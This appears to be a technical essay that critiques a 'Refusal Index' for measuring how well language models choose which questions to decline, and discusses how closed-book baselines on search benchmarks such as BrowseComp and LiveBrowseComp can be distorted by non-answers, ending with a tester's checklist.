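Pan and colleagues tested 16 models on five datasets. Two are closed-book: SimpleQA and PreciseWikiQA, a set of 2,000 questions generated from Wikipedia. The other three come from FaithEval, which supplies documents that are misleading, contradictory or missing the answer.

The first pass used four prompts, written to produce different decline rates. Each had ten worked examples and allowed the reply "UNANSWERED". The prompts differed in how strongly they encouraged that reply and in how many of the examples used it, from none to six. In the prompt meant to produce the fewest non-answers, the instruction was to answer only if confident. That sounds stricter than the instruction in the prompt meant to produce the next fewest, so the examples may have mattered more than the instruction. The second-pass instruction was always to answer.

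The table shows how much each measure changed across the four prompts on SimpleQA, averaged over five of the models. The first column is the absolute difference in the measure between the runs with the most and the fewest non-answers, divided by the measure's mean. The second is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

| Measure | Gap between extreme prompts | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|
| Decline rate | 98% | 0.39 |
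| Accuracy | 80% | 0.31 |
| F-score | 54% | 0.22 |
| Accuracy given attempted | 49% | 0.19 |
| Refusal Index | 18% | 0.09 |

Pan and colleagues report an average gap of only 7% for the index, but rises in some models cancel falls in others. Without that cancellation, the average is 18%, and the index is still much steadier than the alternatives. The exception is Gemma 3 12B, whose index moved by 42%.

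The index ranked models less consistently than the F-score did. Across eight test settings, agreement between its rankings was 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.90 for the F-score and 0.25 for random values. Pan and colleagues argue that the F-score is consistent mostly because accuracy is. When they statistically removed the effects of accuracy and decline rate, the index was more consistent, at 0.49 compared with 0.39 for the F-score. When they removed only the effect of decline rate, the index was less consistent, at 0.35 compared with 0.48.

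### Differences between models

These are the results for all 16 models on SimpleQA.

| Model | Right in first pass | Declined | Index | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9% | 85% | 0.52 | 0.45 to 0.60 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2% | 93% | 0.52 | 0.41 to 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5% | 74% | 0.49 | 0.45 to 0.53 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16% | 50% | 0.42 | 0.36 to 0.49 |
| Mistral Large | 19% | 43% | 0.39 | 0.35 to 0.42 |
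| Llama 3.1 70B | 3% | 84% | 0.38 | 0.28 to 0.47 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3% | 68% | 0.34 | 0.28 to 0.40 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 4% | 71% | 0.34 | 0.29 to 0.39 |
| Qwen3-235B | 38% | 36% | 0.33 | 0.30 to 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 42% | 0.30 | 0.23 to 0.36 |
| GLM-4.5 | 6% | 79% | 0.30 | 0.22 to 0.37 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 6% | 0.28 | 0.19 to 0.37 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 13% | 31% | 0.27 | 0.19 to 0.34 |
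| Gemma 3 12B | 5% | 16% | 0.25 | −0.07 to 0.19 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 5% | 71% | 0.15 | 0.06 to 0.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 8% | 41% | 0.12 | 0.03 to 0.20 |

Gemma's index lies outside its own interval, so at least one of those numbers is wrong.

Qwen3-235B's F-score is three times as high as Claude Sonnet 4's (0.45 against 0.15), but by the index, Sonnet was better at choosing which questions to decline. Turning on reasoning did not change Qwen3-32B's index.

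Pan and colleagues conclude that model family predicts the index better than size or accuracy does. Both Claude models and most of the Qwen models scored above what their accuracy would predict, and the Gemini, GPT-4.1 and GLM models scored below. The Claude result is fairly convincing. The general claim is weaker, because most families have only two models, and these can differ a lot, as the two Gemini and the two GLM models do. Pan and colleagues also report no strong link between the index and the decline rate, but the two have a correlation of about 0.5 across the 16 pairs in the table. Changing one model's decline rate may not change its index, but models that decline more tend to score higher, perhaps because developers who train for caution also train it better.

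The index also depends on the questions. All five models tested on PreciseWikiQA scored higher there than on SimpleQA, averaging 0.48 against 0.37. Comparing two models' scores from different question sets is therefore unreliable.

### Whether a forced guess shows what the model knew

The method counts a correct answer in the second pass as knowledge the model withheld in the first, and a wrong answer as a gap in its knowledge. However, as with any forced guess, luck or a different wording could have changed the result.

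A model can also decline a question again on the second run. Pan and colleagues grade this as wrong, which raises the index. Suppose the model that declines 500 questions at random declines 100 of them a second time. It would have got about 50 of those right, but they now count as wrong. Its index rises from 0 to about 0.15 although its choices were random. Pan and colleagues say most models rarely decline twice, but a tester should count and report the cases.

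The two passes also use different prompts, which might themselves change how accurately a model answers. Pan and colleagues compared pairs of prompts on questions that the model answered under both, and found over 90% agreement on whether the answer was right. But on a benchmark this hard, agreement can be high simply because most answers are wrong under both prompts. A model that gets 6% of its answers right, as Gemma did, would reach 89% agreement even if its right answers under the two prompts were unrelated.

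Better support comes from *I-CALM*, which also collects a guess after each "I don't know". GPT-5 mini attempted about half as many PopQA questions with the short prompt that allows "I don't know" as with the long one about confidence, payoffs and norms. With the guesses included, its accuracy was about 48% with the short prompt and 45% with the long one, calculated from the published rates. The prompt therefore affected the model's willingness to answer much more than what it could produce when pressed. With the short prompt, the model initially withheld 53% of the answers it would have got right, which left them out of its first-pass score.

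Some evidence suggests that knowledge and willingness are also separate inside a model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. In Llama 3.2 3B, one probe could identify the questions the model would decline, and another could tell right from wrong among the answers it gave. The paper found much less evidence of a second signal in Qwen3.

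### Whether the normal model fits

A two-by-two table can't show whether the hidden scores follow bell curves. It has three independent numbers, and the model has three adjustable parameters (two thresholds and ρ). *Measuring Dependence between Events* (2024) notes that exactly one ρ reproduces a given table, unless the table is at the very limit of what its totals allow. The model therefore fits even if the scores don't follow bell curves.

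Pan and colleagues compared the normal model with three other ways of linking the two scores, fitting each to the same tables, and found that the normal model had the best average fit. But all four models can reproduce any table in which declining and being wrong go together, so they should fit such tables equally well. One of the alternatives, the Student-t model, includes the normal model as a limiting case, so its best fit cannot be worse than the normal model's, yet its reported fit was worse. The differences probably come from how the fitting program ran.

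The bell-curve assumption matters a great deal in principle. Grønneberg, Moss and Foldnes (2020), in *Partial Identification of Latent Correlations with Binary Data*, prove that yes-or-no data alone can't narrow down the correlation between hidden scores. Such data can narrow down a rank correlation a little. For a table split down the middle, a theorem in *Relation between Blomqvist's beta and other measures of concordance of copulas* (2019) gives the full range of possible values, which is −0.49 to 0.96 in the worked example. The bell-curve assumption selects the estimate of 0.57 from that range. The extremes require very contrived patterns, so the true value is unlikely to be near them, but the interval from resampling the questions doesn't include this uncertainty.

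Some indirect evidence counts against the bell curves. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) ran three small models on 8,000 trivia and search-engine questions at seven temperatures and measured confidence by the probability each model gave its own answer. In all 42 conditions, confidence was more spread out for right answers than for wrong ones, often by a wide margin. If reluctance to answer behaved the same way, the normal model would fit poorly, because it implies equal spreads when half the answers are wrong. But Cacioli measured confidence in an answer, which need not match the tendency to decline.

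A real test needs more than two levels for each score. A tester could run both passes four times on every question and count how many times, from 0 to 4, the language model declined and how many times it was wrong. The resulting five-by-five table has 15 more independent numbers than the statistical model has parameters. *smartcor* (2026), a statistics package, includes a test for such tables.

The most useful check so far does not rely on the normal model. Pan and colleagues asked each question 100 times, recorded how often the model answered, and used AUROC, a standard measure, to calculate how well that frequency separated right answers from wrong ones. Across models, the index had a correlation of 0.85 with AUROC, higher than any other score they tried. The index therefore seems to put models in roughly the right order with a small fraction of the queries. Its absolute size is less certain.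 For Qwen3-32B, AUROC was above 0.91 on a mixed set of questions, which is very good, while the index on SimpleQA was a modest 0.34.

### Prompt wording and sampling noise

Prompts that only ask for more or less caution seem to have little effect on how well a model chooses what to decline, but other prompts can improve it. Pan and colleagues infer from the stability across their four prompts that prompting in general has little effect. However, applying their formula to the rates in *I-CALM* gives GPT-5 mini an index of 0.58 with the short prompt and 0.64 with the long one, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite goes from 0.50 to 0.62. With over 14,000 questions, these gains are too large to be chance. Because the index depends on both the model and the prompt, a tester should publish both with it.

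Randomness in the responses lowers the estimate. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of declining and a 40% chance of being wrong on each question in one half of the set, and that both chances are 60% in the other half. Ranking the questions by either chance gives the same order, so the index is 1 by definition. But if the two outcomes are independent on each question, both will occur on only about 26% of questions in a single run, giving an estimate of 0.06. Real models are more consistent than this on most questions, but the estimate still combines how well a model ranks the questions with how consistently it acts on that ranking. This combined measure may be more relevant to a user who asks only once.

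Temperature should be the same in both passes because it changes both the model's answers and its willingness to give them. In Cacioli's tests, one model's accuracy fell from 59.2% at a temperature of 0.1 to 33.6% at 2.0. Pan and colleagues used 0.7 throughout.

The index also needs about 25% more questions than the F-score for the same relative precision. In the worked example, its standard error with 1,000 questions is about 0.04, so two models with indices of 0.52 and 0.45 would be hard to tell apart on SimpleQA Verified.

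### Later use

No published replication or direct criticism of the index seems to exist, though *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* (2026) cites the paper, which appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. *I-CALM* uses almost the same design without citing the paper, and reports selectivity, which needs no assumption about bell curves. In the worked example, selectivity is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. But selectivity can change when a model merely becomes more or less willing to answer, which is the problem the index was meant to solve. Both measures come from the same four counts, so a tester can publish the counts and let readers calculate either.

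Epoch AI may already have the data to do this for SimpleQA Verified, since it ran many of the same models first on the bare questions and later with an instruction to guess. The later runs covered every question, which is better than repeating only the declined ones. The tester can then measure accuracy on all the questions under the same prompt, and can see how many of the model's original answers change under the new prompt.

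## Testing search benchmarks with search switched off

A model's memory can inflate its score on a search benchmark, just as a search tool attached by mistake inflates its score on SimpleQA Verified. A question the model can answer from memory doesn't test whether it can search, so evaluators run search benchmarks a second time with search switched off to get a closed-book baseline. If the model declines questions it could have answered in that run, the baseline comes out too low.

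The best-known search benchmark is OpenAI's BrowseComp, with 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. BrowseComp-ZH has 289 similar questions in Chinese. One question asks for the title of a television drama and gives scattered facts about its actors, such as the year one of them entered the entertainment industry. A person might search for hours, but a model that has learned enough about Chinese television might name the drama immediately.

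*BrowseComp-ZH* (Zhou, Leon and colleagues, 2025) found that models without browsing often declined to answer, saying they couldn't search. The researchers therefore told these models to give a concrete answer from their own knowledge instead of telling the user to search. With this instruction, OpenAI's o1 answered 29.1% of the questions correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro 27.3%. There are no scores without the instruction, so its effect is unknown.

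### How non-answers distort the baseline

Suppose a model without search answers 30% of the questions correctly, declines 40% and gets the rest wrong. If it would get a quarter of the declined questions right when made to answer, it can answer 40% of the questions from memory. If it scores 60% with search, search adds 20 points, but a tester who compares that with the original 30% score would report a gain of 30.

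*Think Big, Search Small* (2026) used scores without retrieval to choose a model that would write answers from a separate search agent's findings. The model needed to be one that didn't already know the answers. Without retrieval, DeepSeek got 36.65% of 3,869 questions right and Qwen3-32B got 18.58%, so the paper used Qwen. The low score justifies that choice only if Qwen tried to answer, since refusals would also lower its score.

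In *EvoBrowseComp*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) plan to remove questions from their benchmark each year if most leading models can answer them without tools. Kimi K2.6 got none of their 400 English questions right without tools, which could mean it knew none of the answers or declined to give them. If models decline during the yearly check, questions they have memorised will stay in the benchmark.

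### LiveBrowseComp's closed-book runs

In the most detailed study of the problem, *LiveBrowseComp* (May 2026), Fan, Wang and colleagues first ran six models without tools on BrowseComp, BrowseComp-ZH and two broader benchmarks. On BrowseComp, MiniMax M2.5 got 44.5% and DeepSeek V4 Pro had the lowest score, 20.4%. Kimi K2.6 got 62.0% on BrowseComp-ZH.

These are best-of-four scores, meaning a question counted as correct if the model got it right in at least one of four tries. MiniMax's average over the four tries could be anywhere from 11.1%, if it never got the same question right twice, to 44.5%, if it got the same questions right every time. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* reports the 44.5% without mentioning the four tries.

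The prompt told the models to use only their own knowledge, to "commit to your best answer" and to make an educated guess when uncertain. If a GLM or Kimi model reached the length limit while still reasoning, the harness cut the reasoning short and could write the opening answer tag itself, leaving the model to fill in the rest. These conditions probably led to few non-answers, but Fan and colleagues don't report an attempt rate, and their grader counts a missing answer as wrong.

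The set-up also differed between models. DeepSeek V4 Pro ran with its reasoning switched off, which may have lowered its score considerably. In Zhou and colleagues' closed-book results, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 scored 23.2%, compared with 8.7% for DeepSeek V3. Some of the gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax may therefore come from the settings rather than from the facts stored in each model.

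In *Glasseek*, Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) report lower closed-book scores on BrowseComp. GPT-5.5 scores up to 28%, while models built on the much smaller Qwen3.5-35B-A3B average 1.5%, so one model's baseline is a poor estimate of another's.

### Removing the supporting pages

For the second test, Fan and colleagues used BrowseComp-Plus, a subset of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents. They removed every document that supported a correct answer and left the irrelevant and misleading ones, so the models could still search but could not find the evidence. The table gives best-of-four scores.

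| Model | No search | Search with the evidence removed |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |

All six did worse with this search than with none. Fan and colleagues conclude that fruitless searching leads agents to abandon correct answers they already had. This may be part of the explanation, but the prompts also differed. The closed-book prompt asked for a guess, while the default search prompt told models to "avoid unsupported speculation" and to answer once they had enough information. An agent following the second prompt might well withhold a correct guess after finding nothing to support it, and many users would want it to. The results don't separate wrong answers from non-answers, so they can't show which happened.

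In BrowseComp-ZH, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 23.2% to 7.6% when it could search. Zhou and colleagues suggest that unreliable pages overrode what the model knew. However, the version with search was DeepSeek's chat product, and its prompt didn't include the instruction to answer from the model's own knowledge, so these differences may also have contributed to the drop.

Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026), in *DeepStress*, did count non-answers separately. They replaced the search engine with a program that generated documents to specification, and in one condition every document was unrelated to the question. They used 400 questions, half from BrowseComp-Plus and half from the easier HotpotQA. The table shows GPT-5 mini's results, with the first column averaging its scores on the two sets.

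| Reasoning effort | Right without search | Right with irrelevant documents | Abstained with irrelevant documents | Ran out of tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 31.5% | 31.2% | 44.0% | 0% |
| Medium | 33.8% | 31.2% | 23.5% | 22.0% |
| High | 35.3% | 24.0% | 0.8% | 70.0% |

At low effort, useless search results barely hurt the model's performance. The large drop came at high effort, when the model used up its 100 tool calls on 70% of the questions without answering. Running out of tool calls is less likely to explain the drop Fan and colleagues found, because their harness prompted the model for a final answer at the limit. Their documents were also more misleading, since many looked relevant. But GPT-5 mini's 44% abstention rate at low effort shows how often a model may decline to answer when its searches fail. Repeating Fan and colleagues' test with the same request for a guess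 in both conditions would show how much of the drop remains.

### Where the search queries came from

In the third test, Fan and colleagues traced the origin of each search query on BrowseComp-Plus. They counted a query as the model's own if its key information first appeared in the model's reasoning rather than in a retrieved document. More than half of every model's queries were its own, and the share rose above 60% in later rounds. The Decoder reports a later share of 70% to 80%.

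In another test, when a search returned evidence for the right answer, the four models used it within the next three rounds only 25% to 32% of the time. Fan and colleagues call the overall pattern "intrinsic knowledge dependence", meaning that agents guess from memory and search mainly to confirm the guess.

### 335 questions on recent facts

To prevent models from scoring well from memory, Fan and colleagues built a new benchmark, also called LiveBrowseComp. Each of its 335 questions depends on at least one fact from the 90 days before they built it. The facts come from databases of news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports results and earthquakes, and a filter removed widely reported events. Reviewers dropped a question if older sources could replace all the recent evidence, or if any of three people solved it within 30 minutes. In a separate comparison, people solved 31%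 of the new questions and 30% of BrowseComp's.

Without search, every model scored below 2%, answering at most six questions correctly. Because the prompt pushed the models to guess, these scores are good evidence that they didn't know the answers.

That evidence applies only to the models of the time. One of the source events, a short film released on 2 March 2026, falls before Claude Opus 5's knowledge cutoff at the end of May 2026. Anyone using the same 335 questions on a newer model needs to run the baseline again.

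With search, the 11 models' average scores ranged from 28.0% to 43.2% on the new questions, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. Fan and colleagues describe the drop as roughly 25 to 40 points, but the drop in their figures ranges from 14 to 36. The size of the drop didn't closely follow how much a model remembered. GLM 5.1 lost 34 points and MiniMax M2.5 lost 32, although MiniMax's closed-book score was almost twice as high.

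They also say that rankings on older benchmarks no longer reliably predict performance on the new one. That claim depends mostly on DeepSeek V3.2, which rises from last place to sixth. Its BrowseComp score matches the one that the *EvoBrowseComp* paper takes from DeepSeek's own report, so it may come from a different set-up. Without that model, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.92. BrowseComp scores overstate how well these models search, but they seem to put most of the models in roughly the right order.

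### LiveSearchBench's automatic approach

*LiveSearchBench* (2025) also uses recent facts, but a program writes the questions. The program compares two copies of the Wikidata database, made a few months apart, and picks out facts added or changed in between. It then writes questions at three levels of difficulty and checks against the newer copy that each has exactly one answer.

The researchers made one batch of 300 questions from changes in late 2021 and another from changes between May and August 2025. Without search, Qwen2.5 14B averaged 20.9% on the older batch and 7.0% on the newer one. This benchmark has an advantage over LiveBrowseComp because its older batch comes from the same program, while LiveBrowseComp has to use BrowseComp for comparison. It is also much cheaper to update than a benchmark that needs paid question writers and reviewers.

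The weakness is that editors can add old facts to Wikidata. If an editor added a long-dead painter's birth date in July 2025, the program would date the fact to 2025, although a model could have learned it years earlier. LiveBrowseComp's reviewers looked for older sources to catch such questions.

Memory explains only part of the difference between the batches. The best search score for Qwen2.5 14B fell from 54.8% on the older batch to 28.4% on the newer one, so the newer answers were also harder to find. The LiveSearchBench paper says that retrieval helped more on the newer batch, but for this model standard retrieval added 32 points on the older batch and only 20 on the newer one. The gain on the newer batch was larger only relative to the closed-book score.

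The same researchers tested older question sets by giving models many tries from memory and one try with search. With enough tries, the models' scores from memory often matched or beat their scores with search. The comparison favors memory, since repeated tries would also have raised the search scores.

### Whether guessing first is a fault

Someone who recognises a television drama from two clues will look up that drama, not the career of every actor in the question. This is good research, and it gives the user a checked answer sooner. So a high share of queries based on the model's own ideas is not a fault in itself. Some of those ideas may also be sound inferences from pages the model has already read.

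Basing a query on a guess becomes a fault when the agent sticks with a wrong guess. Fan and colleagues report that agents often just rephrased a query after a failed search. The low use of supporting evidence is more worrying than the origin of the queries, because it means that agents often found the right page but didn't use it. The three-round limit excludes evidence that an agent used later, so the true rate of use may be somewhat higher.

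Whether a benchmark should count answers from memory depends on what the score is for. Someone choosing an assistant for general questions can reasonably count memory and search together. A company that wants an agent to search its internal documents needs to measure search separately, because the model has never seen those documents.

One alternative is to score the search itself. In *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026), an agent succeeds on the BrowseComp-Wikipedia benchmark only if it retrieves the page that supports the answer. It gets no credit for answering from memory alone, but it can still guess the answer and then fetch the page, so a good memory remains an advantage.

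### Running a closed-book baseline

A closed-book baseline measures only what the model remembers. It doesn't show whether an agent found the benchmark's answers online, which can also inflate scores. When Pang and colleagues blocked pages containing the answers and restricted access to local files, one agent, Agents-A1, fell from 63.4% to 58.3% accuracy on BrowseComp.

1. Remove the search tool and every mention of it from the prompt. Keep the model version, reasoning setting and grader the same as in the search run, and check that the tool log is empty.
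2. Run every question once with no added instruction and once with a request for a best guess, such as Epoch AI's. Publish the attempt rate for both runs, and use accuracy in the second as the estimate of what memory covers.
3. If the model still declines some questions, give a range. A model that gets 38% right and declines 5% could know anything from 38% to 43% of the answers.
4. Repeat both the closed-book and the search runs the same number of times. Compare averages with averages and best-of-four scores with best-of-four scores.
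5. Record when each answer first became public and compare the date with the model's knowledge cutoff. Right answers to later questions should be very rare. If they aren't, either the dates are wrong or the answers are easy to guess. One LiveBrowseComp question, for example, asks only for a year.
6. Report the search score separately for questions the model never got right without search. Suppose it knows 400 of 1,000 answers from memory, and with search gets 380 of those and 270 of the other 600 right. Its overall score is 65%, but it found only 45% of the answers it didn't already know.

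The remaining 600 questions will differ from model to model, and a model with a better memory may be left with harder ones, so to rank models by how well they search, the tester should use only the questions that none of them answered from memory.
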